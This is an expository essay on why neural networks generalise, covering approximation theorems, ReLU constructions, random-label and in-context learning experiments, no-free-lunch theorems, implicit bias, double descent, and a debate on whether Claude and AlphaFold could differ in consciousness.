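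Now suppose we want a curve with heights 1, 3 and 2 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Shift a bump to each place and scale it to the right height:

1·T(x) + 3·T(x − 1) + 2·T(x − 2)

At x = 2 the other two bumps are zero, so the sum is 3, which is the chosen value. At x = 1.5 the first two bumps are both at half height, so the sum is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The sum of the overlapping bumps joins the chosen points with straight lines.

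The theorem can be proved for one input by approximating a continuous curve with straight lines that join many points on it. On a bounded interval, the points can always be close enough together that the curve changes by less than ε between neighbours. The joined line is then never more than ε away from the curve.

The bumps use more ReLUs than necessary. *Finite Element Representation Network (FERN) for Operator Learning* (2025) gives a shorter formula, with one ReLU for each straight piece, multiplied by the change of slope where that piece begins. For x² between 0 and 1, with a point every 0.1, the formula becomes

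0.1·r(x) + 0.2·r(x − 0.1) + 0.2·r(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·r(x − 0.9)

These ten units are never off by more than 0.0025. A hundred units would bring the error down to 0.000025.

This network also shows why the region has to be bounded. Its last bend is at x = 0.9, and after that its output is a straight line. At x = 2 it gives 2.9 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Adding units can move the last bend further out, but a network with finitely many units always has one, and x² keeps curving beyond it.

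### Flat pieces

He and colleagues note that a ReLU network always computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, the kind produced by joining points with straight lines. The network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and within each region it computes Ax + b for some fixed A and b. The small facets of Freeborn's fitted landscape are regions of this kind. Conversely, a ReLU network can exactly represent any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces.

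With two or more inputs, an exact bump takes a second hidden layer. A unit in the first layer folds the surface along an entire line, and the fold runs on forever, whereas the folds around a bump have to stop. One solution is to feed two one-dimensional bumps into another ReLU:

r(T(x) + T(y) − 1)

This function is a pyramid with height 1 at the point (1, 1), and it is zero outside a small diamond around that point. A proof by He and colleagues shows that no network with one hidden layer can exactly represent certain piecewise-linear functions of two inputs. This does not contradict Cybenko's result, which guarantees only an approximation.

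Language models also contain steps that are not piecewise linear, such as the formula that turns scores into probabilities, so the description in terms of flat pieces does not apply to them exactly.

### How many units

Hornik and colleagues say that their results do not address how many units a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Cybenko suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

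The number of bumps needed in the bump construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten bumps cover the range of one input, covering two inputs at the same spacing takes 10 × 10 = 100, and three take 1,000. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would take 10⁷⁸⁴ bumps, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this kind of construction "essentially a lookup table", because it stores a separate value for every small cell of the input space.

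Small networks classify images well, so the functions people want must be much easier to approximate than continuous functions in general. Tresp (2024), in *An Introduction to Function Approximation for Machine Learning*, lists several possible reasons. The function may be smooth. In the extreme case, a linear function of 10,000 inputs needs only 10,001 terms. The function may also be complicated in only a few places, or be composed of simpler functions. Finally, realistic inputs may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, so that most of the input space doesn't matter.

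A theorem that Andrew Barron proved in 1993 makes one version of this precise. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves. Barron's measure B adds up the sizes of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency, so a function with a lot of rapid oscillation has a large B. As Zhao presents the result, a network with one hidden layer of N units can achieve an average squared error of at most

C·B² / N

where C depends on the region and on some conventions. Quadrupling the number of units halves the typical error, whether there are two inputs or 784. The number of inputs can still creep in through B, but the bound contains no grid.

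Depth can also reduce the number of units needed. The function g(x) = T(2x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of g produces two peaks, because the inner function covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies use 30 units and produce 512 peaks, made of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same function would need at least 1,023 units.

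### Polynomials and lookup tables

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the successes of neural networks were "not just flukes" but reflected the networks' general ability to approximate functions. They also held that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a definite relationship between input and output.

This was a reasonable claim in 1989, when people still remembered Minsky and Papert's result and larger networks might have had a hidden limit. But the ability to approximate any continuous function can't explain why networks succeed where polynomials and lookup tables don't, because those methods have it too. Karl Weierstrass showed in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, and the same is true with many inputs, yet nobody has built a chatbot by fitting a polynomial to text from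 the internet. A lookup table can also approximate any such function if its cells are fine enough.

Leshno and colleagues' own proof brings out how little is special to networks here. For a smooth σ, they show that networks can imitate every polynomial, and then they appeal to Weierstrass. (Their rule against polynomials applies to σ, whose degree is fixed. Weierstrass lets the degree grow.)

Barron's theorem and the sawtooth are better candidates for an explanation because they concern what networks can do with a modest number of units. But they show only that good parameters exist. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning", and the other approximation results don't either.

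The theorem also doesn't determine which function a particular network will compute. Hornik and colleagues prove that n hidden units are enough to match any n examples exactly, whatever their outputs. A network with enough units can therefore represent correct multiplication, or multiplication that is correct except that 17 × 23 gives 381 instead of 391.

### Networks that a language model wrote

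Researchers usually test whether training can reach a function by training a network and checking the result. If the network fails, the cause could be the architecture or the training. To tell which, someone has to produce good weights for the same architecture without training, which was laborious until recently.

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a plain-language description of each task and a fixed architecture. The model then wrote a short program that set every weight, without using examples or gradient descent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that twelve of the fifteen resulting small networks are exactly right on every input of a stated kind. One of the twelve, the network for days of the week, first needed a correction because it contained a 4 instead of a 5, which put every date off by a day.

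The language model might have remembered some of these constructions. To check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new tasks with random tables, such as made-up calendars and check-digit schemes, and gave each to a fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Twenty-five of the first attempts were exactly right. The other five, all for tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar amount tested.

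For ten tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent. They tried several learning rates and used either the written network's architecture or a version up to four times as wide, so each trained network was large enough to represent the written solution. They chose the settings that did best on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, then trained three final networks from different random starts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in nine of their comparisons.

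| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Written | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | About half of 1–3,999 | The rest | 100 | 95.8–97.3 |
| Roman numerals | 1–999 | 1,000–3,999 | 100 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 1900–2099 | Other centuries | 100 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Distances in a maze | Up to 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 | 100 | 0.005–0.15 |
| Card-number checksum | 10.2 million numbers | New numbers | 100 | 49.3–51.0 |
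| Is this Sudoku valid? | Random grids | New grids | 100 | 100 |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Random molecules | 100-atom molecules | 100 | 100 |
| Network routing | 3,000 packets | New packets | 100 | 98.2–98.5 |
| Is the king in check? | 20,000 positions | New positions | 100 | 88.9–89.1 |

The three networks trained on numerals up to 999 (second row) read held-out numerals in that range almost perfectly but got every numeral from 1,000 up wrong. Their training data included the letter M, but only in the numerals for 900 to 999, where it is always part of CM, as in CMXLII for 942. No training numeral began with M or had two Ms in a row. The written network had the same kind of architecture, with only 513 weights, and read all 3,999 numerals correctly.

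Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the language model read the rules while gradient descent saw only examples, and the numerals up to 999 don't determine what M is worth at the start of a numeral. They prove a general version of this for functions such as tax schedules. If two schedules agree up to some income and then diverge, it is impossible to tell them apart using examples from below that income, so any learning method must miss at least one of them by at least half the gap. Networks trained on incomes up to $500,000 underestimated the tax on higher incomes by about $31,000 on average.

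This kind of failure doesn't fit well into Hornik and colleagues' list. Roman numerals have definite values, 513 weights were enough, and the trained networks had learned their examples. Better learning from the same examples would not necessarily have helped, so "inadequate learning" is an awkward label for the result.

The card-number checksum is a clearer case of training failing to find a function that the network can represent. The Luhn rule doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the sum of all the resulting digits is a multiple of 10. A network whose weights were written directly, rather than trained, classifies all 10¹⁶ possible numbers correctly. The trained networks did no better than chance, even at four times the width, although here they had more than ten million training numbers from the same range as the test numbers.

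Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If you know 15 digits of a random 16-digit number, the chance that the number is valid is still one in ten. A network that has learned to use only 15 of the digits predicts validity no better than one that has learned nothing. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and this task allows hardly any. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem is about a family of such checksums as a whole, not Luhn's in particular, so it is consistent with the failure but doesn't strictly imply it.

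The Sudoku result shows that a failed training run may simply have been too short. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had earlier claimed that gradient descent could not find the rule for a valid grid, and in runs of 8,000 steps the best networks reached only about 60% accuracy. After 30,000 steps, every network got every test grid right, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

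## The same training procedure on different data

People who think fitting explains everything often add that the mechanism is the same whatever the data. This is true of the update rule, which contains nothing specific to cats, grammar or proteins and trains networks on all three. Architectures have also become more alike. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers once built a different kind of program for each kind of data, whereas transformers can now handle all of them.

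The update rule uses the gradient of a loss on particular examples, so the data affect training from the first step. To find out how much they matter, one can keep the same architecture and the same update rule, change only the data, and see what else changes.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. One frog might now be labeled a truck and the next a ship. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the networks had something to fit, but fitting them could not help the networks classify new photographs.

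They trained several networks on the true labels and again on the random ones, with the same settings. The table gives accuracies as percentages. Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition architectures, used here in reduced versions.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
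| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, guessing is right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test photographs right. With the true labels, the figures were 99.53% and 59.80%.

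The networks could fit random labels even when noise replaced the photographs. The loss started falling sooner on noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because two patches of noise differ more than two photographs of frogs do, which makes them easier to label differently.

Hornik and colleagues had already proved that n hidden units can match any n examples. Zhang and colleagues show that 2n + d weights are enough when each example has d inputs. The d weights project the examples onto a line at different points, and one ReLU per example then bends the function to the right values, as in the construction for x². Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so matching them takes 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has twelve times as many.

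Researchers were surprised that such networks generalise at all. As Freeborn explains, older learning theory predicted that a model able to memorise its examples would mostly do so, and would then do badly on new ones. One standard guarantee of good generalisation depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. The guarantee weakens as that fit improves. These networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on their error on new examples.

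The two Inception networks have the same architecture, loss, update rule and training accuracy, but one classifies 86% of new photographs correctly and the other does no better than guessing. As with the answers 391 and 381, what the two have in common can't explain the difference, which here comes from the labels in their training data.

The networks in the table did well on true labels without weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both are forms of regularisation, which engineers use to discourage memorisation. Turning on weight decay and training on randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86% to 89%. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where it raised the accuracy from 60% to 78%, but even 60% is about 600 times better than guessing. It also didn't reliably prevent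 memorisation. With both dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them on CIFAR-10.

The experiment doesn't explain why the network trained on the true labels did well on new photographs. Some setting of its weights would match all 50,000 true labels and give nonsense on every other photograph. Training found a better function, so the method has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some fitting functions rather than others.

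### Shared patterns first

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that the optimisation method is insensitive to properties of the data, since it works even on random labels. That is fair if "works" means reaching a low training loss, but how the network reaches that loss does depend on properties of the data.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise. In one experiment they trained a network 100 times, from different random starts, and stopped each run after a single pass through the data. With real images, the runs tended to agree. The network classified some images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With noise instead of images, which examples it got right looked random. All examples should be about equally hard for a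 network that stores each one separately, so the easy images suggest that the network was using patterns that many images shared.

They also varied the size of the training set. Adding examples lengthened training much more on noise than on real data. Each new noise example is one more thing to store, whereas a new photograph of a frog is partly redundant after a thousand others.

The most informative runs used a mixture of true and random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues measured the function's complexity by counting the images for which a change too small to notice, at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, could alter the predicted class. This count rose sharply as the network fitted the random labels.

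Arpit and colleagues observed this order but did not rigorously explain it, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out. More is known about deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear step. They learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit the noise late. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives an informal reason for the order in ordinary networks. Mislabelled examples pull the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while examples that share a pattern pull the weights in similar directions.

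Suppose a model is trained on ten pictures of cats, eight labeled "cat" and two mislabeled "not a cat". The desired output is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "not a cat". The model's output for each picture is s + p, where s is a weight that all cat pictures share, because they all have pointed ears, and p is a weight that only that picture uses. All the weights start at 0, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

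On the first step, the eight correct labels push s up and the two wrong ones push it down, for a net push of 6. Each p gets a push of only 1, up or down. With a step size of 0.05, s becomes 0.3, and each p becomes 0.05 or −0.05. The output for a mislabelled picture is therefore 0.25, which still counts as "cat".

| Steps | Correctly labelled picture | Mislabelled picture | New cat picture |
|---|---|---|---|
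| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.55 |

For nine steps the function gives the mislabelled cats the right answer. It then fits their wrong labels using their private weights, and a new cat still gets a positive output. If the labels are instead random, with five of each, the pushes on s cancel exactly and s never moves. The private weights fit all ten labels, and a new cat gets 0, which favours neither label. The same training rule fits both sets of labels perfectly, but only the first function gives the right answer for a new cat.

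The weights in a real network aren't labelled as shared or private, so this is an illustration rather than a proof. Networks also don't always learn patterns before they memorise examples. The survey says there is sufficient evidence that pattern learning dominates early in training and memorisation later, but the grokking network described earlier memorised its examples first.

### No free lunch

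The ten cats had something in common that the network could use. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning method works only when the data happens to have a pattern that the method can use.

Suppose a method learns from some labelled examples and must then predict the labels, each 0 or 1, of the two remaining inputs. The correct labels could be 11, 10, 01 or 00. If all four pairs are equally likely, a method that predicts 11 will get two, one, one or none right, an average of one in two. Any other prediction has the same average. The physicist David Wolpert proved a version of this result in 1996, in which every method, even one that does the opposite of what seems sensible, has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes.

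Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who run the same tests of several learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

Nobody would hire the second scientist, of course. Wolpert isn't claiming that all problems are equally likely in the real world. For him, the main lesson lies in a formula behind the theorems, in which a method's performance is the inner product of two lists. Both lists run over all the functions that might be the true one. The first describes the learning method, and the second says how probable each function is. (To take an inner product, multiply the matching entries and add up the results.)

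In the example with two remaining inputs, predicting 11 has an accuracy of 1, 0.5, 0.5 or 0, depending on which possibility is true. If 11 has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the expected accuracy is

1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.8

If 00 has a probability of 0.7 instead, the same method's expected accuracy is 0.2. A complete description of the method gives only the first list. The fitting account describes the method, so explaining why networks succeed on photographs and text also requires knowing something about photographs and text.

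Goldblum and colleagues propose that real datasets have compressibility in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them, but at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by even 20 bits. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible datasets, so almost all the datasets they include have no pattern to find.

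There is almost never a shorter way to record random labels than to list them, even for someone who has the photographs. Listing 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the list must hold that much information about it. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the true CIFAR-10 labels in far fewer bits than a plain list takes, even counting the bits needed to store the network.

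They also found signs that networks favour simple patterns even in data very unlike the kind they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into "images" and gave these to networks built for photographs, which still favoured the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

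Wolpert had already objected that attempts to escape his theorems in this way simply assume some problems are more probable than others. It is not enough to say that real problems are far from uniformly distributed, because they might be non-uniform in a way that hurts your favourite method. Goldblum and colleagues accept that a method's performance depends on how well its bias matches real problems, and they offer evidence that the match is good. Their evidence comes from datasets people have already collected, so relying on it for the next dataset is itself induction. David Hume raised this problem for all learning from experience in 1748, so it's hard to hold it against neural networks in particular.

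A more practical weakness is that "compressible" is such a broad description. English text and protein structures are both compressible, but a network that has learned the regularities of one has learned nothing about the other. Simon and colleagues note that no one has yet found a simple description of real data. "It learned the structure in the data" is a better start than "it was fitted", but we can't use it to predict anything without knowing which structure the network learned.

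### Memorising or reading the prompt

In the experiments so far, changing the data changed what the network had to learn. The data can also determine which of two methods a network uses for the same task.

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives them, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used handwritten characters from many alphabets to investigate where this ability comes from. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight labeled characters followed by a ninth, whose label it had to predict.

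Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights and use them to label the ninth character. If that character had already appeared among the eight, the network could also copy its label from there. Chan and colleagues tested copying with new characters whose labels changed from one prompt to the next, so memorised labels could not help. They tested memory with characters from training that did not appear among the eight.

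When the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character had usually appeared several times among the first eight, the transformer learned to use the prompt. When the characters in a sequence were unrelated, it memorised instead. It also used the prompt more when there were more different characters, presumably because there was more to memorise. Words in natural text are bursty too, since a rare name that has occurred once in an article will probably occur again. A few words are also very common, while most are rare. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters a similar distribution, a single network could learn both methods.

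The result also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn to use the prompt when trained on the same data.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the choice between methods more precisely. They trained a transformer to read noisy input-output pairs from a linear function and predict the next output. The functions for each training run came from a fixed pool, and they varied the pool's size between runs, from a handful to about a million.

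With one input, each function has the form y = wx, and the two points used earlier, (1, 2) and (2, 4), can serve as the prompt. Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 4. A network that has memorised the pool will work out which slope fits the prompt better. The squared errors add up to 5 for a slope of 1 and to 20 for a slope of 4, so it will choose 1 and predict 3 at x = 3. The other method is ridge regression, which estimates the slope from the prompt and shrinks it slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

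w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + λ)

With λ = 0.25, this gives 10 / 5.25 = 1.90, and the prediction at x = 3 is 5.7. Ridge regression comes close to the function that doubles its input, even though that function was never in the pool.

With small pools, the transformer behaved like the first method and failed on functions from outside the pool. Once the pool contained more than about 2¹⁴ (16,000) functions, it behaved like ridge regression and could handle new ones. The architecture, loss and number of training steps were the same in both cases. Ridge regression is the better method for new functions, but it isn't ideal for the training data, because a predictor that knew the whole pool could have achieved a slightly lower loss.

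The length of training also matters. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied networks that learn to use the prompt and then lose the ability as training continues. A hybrid method replaces it, relying on labels stored in the weights but still needing the right label to appear in the prompt. The two methods compete but share some parts of the network.

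Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which method a transformer will use. They treated its output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Each predictor's share depended on how complex it is and how well it fits the data seen so far. A large pool of training tasks makes the memorising predictor complex, so it needs more training to outweigh the generalising one. The weighted average reproduced the transformers' predictions almost perfectly at every stage of training, without using their internal weights.

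That result may be the best evidence available that a network can be explained from its data and training. The explanation relies on the data, the amount of training and a preference for simplicity. It covers small tasks where the researchers could write down both candidate methods beforehand, and nobody has a list of candidate methods for a chatbot.

### AlphaFold and Claude

If the same procedure can produce such different networks, we should be careful about inferring that networks trained the same way share a nature. In a well-known example about consciousness, the neuroscientist Anil Seth compares chatbots with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. As far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold is conscious, although "under the hood, it is rather similar to an LLM" (a large language model).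 Both run on silicon and use artificial neural networks and transformers, but Seth writes that AlphaFold "just doesn't pull our psychological strings in the same way".

Seth put the point more strongly later in 2026, after the biologist Richard Dawkins had talked with Claude for three days and found himself unable to believe it wasn't conscious. In his reply in The Nerve, Seth wrote that AlphaFold and Claude are much the same underneath, both being algorithms that run on silicon and were trained on vast amounts of data. He concluded that if we are tempted to think one is conscious and the other isn't, this probably reflects our own psychology "rather than an insight into reality".

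This is convincing as a point about human judgement, since people see a mind in fluent talk about feelings but not in a list of atomic coordinates. The comparison also weakens the argument that Claude must be conscious because it is a very large neural network trained on a great deal of data, as AlphaFold fits much of that description. And Claude's talk about its inner life has another possible source, as Seth says, because Claude learned from the large amount that people have written about consciousness.

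Claude and AlphaFold could still differ in whatever matters for consciousness. The two Inception networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random ones, are built more alike than Claude and AlphaFold are. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, but only the one trained on true labels can recognise a frog. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on what a system computes can therefore accept everything Seth says about silicon and training and still hold that Claude might have something AlphaFold lacks. They would then have to say what it is and show that Claude has it.

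Seth has a separate argument against that belief. He doubts that computation of any kind is enough for consciousness, because you can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, and a silicon replacement would need a metabolism to do the same. If he is right, the differences between Claude and AlphaFold don't matter, since neither is alive. But that conclusion rests on his argument about brains, and the similarity of their training adds little to it.

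Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue more broadly that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Fleming (2026), a fellow consciousness researcher, calls their AlphaFold example "salutary" in his reply, *Unconscious by default?*, and agrees that fluent language misleads people. But he objects to how they separate intelligence from consciousness. He says they count anything a system does as intelligence, so no experiment on what an AI system can do could count as evidence that it is conscious.

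Fleming would rather look for the functions that researchers have linked to consciousness in people, such as monitoring one's own thinking or making information available throughout the system. He expects some apparent cases to fail when tested, like a chess program that plays well until someone adds a row to the board. Such tests could give different results for Claude and AlphaFold, even though gradient descent trained both.

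## How training settles on one of the many functions that fit

A network with enough parameters can fit its training examples with many different functions. Most of these functions are useless on new examples, but training usually ends at one that works. The smallest case with more than one perfect fit has two weights and one training example.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the desired output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent starting from the weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), but starting from (2, −1) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). For the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5.

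The data are consistent with many answers for (1, 0), so the starting weights and the update rule determine which one training produces. Since both inputs in the example are 1, the loss has the same slope for both weights, and every step changes them by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore stays at 0 in the first run and at 3 in the second.

A different update rule can lead to a different answer from the same start. If the example is instead the input (1, 2) with the desired output 5, and both weights start at 0, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, so gradient descent ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope. This cancels the factor of two, so both weights end at 1.67.

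The fit that training reaches also depends on how the function depends on its parameters. Suppose we replace w₁ with u₁² and w₂ with u₂², and let gradient descent adjust the u's in very small steps, starting both at 0.01. The slope for each u is then proportional to u itself, so a small difference between them grows quickly. By the time the model fits the example, w₂ has reached 2.49 and w₁ only 0.016.

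| Parameters | Update rule | Final w₁ and w₂ | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ | Gradient descent | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| w₁, w₂ | Adam | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.67 |
| u₁, u₂ | Gradient descent | 0.016 and 2.49 | 0.016 |

### Small weights

In a linear model like this one, gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged, so it ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, that is the fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the first example, (1, 1) has a norm of 1.41 and (2.5, −0.5) has one of 2.55.

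Small weights often help because they make the output change slowly as the input changes. A function that swings sharply between the training points usually needs large weights whose effects nearly cancel at those points.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys attempts to extend this result to real networks. Many researchers believe that gradient descent has a similar built-in bias in those networks, and that it explains much of why they generalise. But this bias depends on the architecture, as the example with u₁ and u₂ suggests, and the survey describes the theoretical understanding of generalisation as still limited. Deep linear networks are biased towards the strongest correlations in the data, and Simon and colleagues report that starting from smaller weights strengthens this bias. The model with u₁ and u₂ showed it by relying almost entirely on one input.

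### More parameters than examples

Statisticians have long distrusted models with many parameters. Freeborn recalls a joke attributed to John von Neumann, that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's statement that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

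On this view, adding parameters first lowers the error on new examples, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then raises it, because the model starts to fit the noise. In large networks, the error often falls again after peaking at about the size where the model can first fit its training data perfectly. Researchers call this pattern double descent. A model with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data is overparameterised.

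A model with three weights is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and there are two training examples. The first has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the correct output, 2. The second has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, but its output is wrongly recorded as 2.3 instead of 2.1. A third input, x₃, is unrelated to the output and is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. We fit models that use more and more of these inputs, starting gradient descent with all weights at zero each time. We then test each model on x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 1, for which the correct output is 3.

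| Weights | Fitted function | Fits both examples? | Test output | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.15x₁ | No | 2.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −x₁ + 3x₂ | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.02x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 0.10x₃ | Yes | 3.08 | 0.08 |

With two weights, only one fit is perfect, and the recording error of 0.2 moves its weights from their true values of 1 and 1 to −1 and 3. With three weights, infinitely many fits are perfect. One of them keeps the weights of −1 and 3 and gives the irrelevant input, x₃, a weight of zero, but its norm is 3.16. Gradient descent finds a fit with a norm of 1.49, in which the weight on x₃ accounts for most of the recording error.

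The third input happened to differ between the two examples. If it had been 1 in both, it would not have helped distinguish them. With many extra inputs, though, some will almost certainly differ between any two examples.

Wilson shows the same rise and fall in an image classifier as its layers become wider, and in a linear model. His explanation is much like the example's. Once many settings fit perfectly, the loss no longer distinguishes between them, and in these models a preference for small or simple solutions determines which one training reaches. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019, but Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

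Large language models are often not overparameterised in this sense, as Wilson also points out. They may be trained on thousands of tokens per parameter and never reach zero loss. However, many functions can predict ordinary text about equally well but make different predictions on unusual text, so training still has to settle on one of them.

### Simple functions and random weights

Another explanation for why large networks generalise is based on their architecture. It holds that most settings of a network's parameters compute simple functions, so even a training method with no bias of its own would tend to find a simple function.

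A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always give 0 and four always give 1. The remaining eleven compute eleven different functions, such as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Only two of the sixteen possible functions on these inputs are constant, but they take up 59% of the settings.

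Suppose we draw settings at random until one gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Of the 27 settings, 14 fit these examples, and 12 of those give 0 for every input. Random drawing therefore has a strong inductive bias towards the simplest function that fits, even though it uses no gradient.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that deep networks are biased toward simple functions. Chris Mingard and colleagues developed the idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), arguing that the bias is strong enough to offset the fact that complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. This fits with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that even untrained language models give higher probabilities to simple sequences.

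If so, gradient descent might not be essential. To test this, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks by several methods that use no gradients, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. One method, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a set fits the training data. With few training examples, where such methods are practical, the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the tendency to generalise does not depend strongly on the method used to find the weights.

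This idea is now called the volume hypothesis. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes it as the claim that gradient descent is about as likely to find a solution with a given test loss as a random choice among the parameters that fit the training data. The "volume" is the size of the region of parameter space that a kind of solution occupies. In earlier experiments, researchers deliberately produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. The regions around these solutions were much smaller than those around ordinary ones, which would explain why ordinary training doesn't find them.

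But tests of the hypothesis have given conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these tests had used training sets of different sizes. They varied the amount of training data and estimated how many settings of small networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient methods generalised better than random sampling, but their advantage usually shrank as the training set grew.

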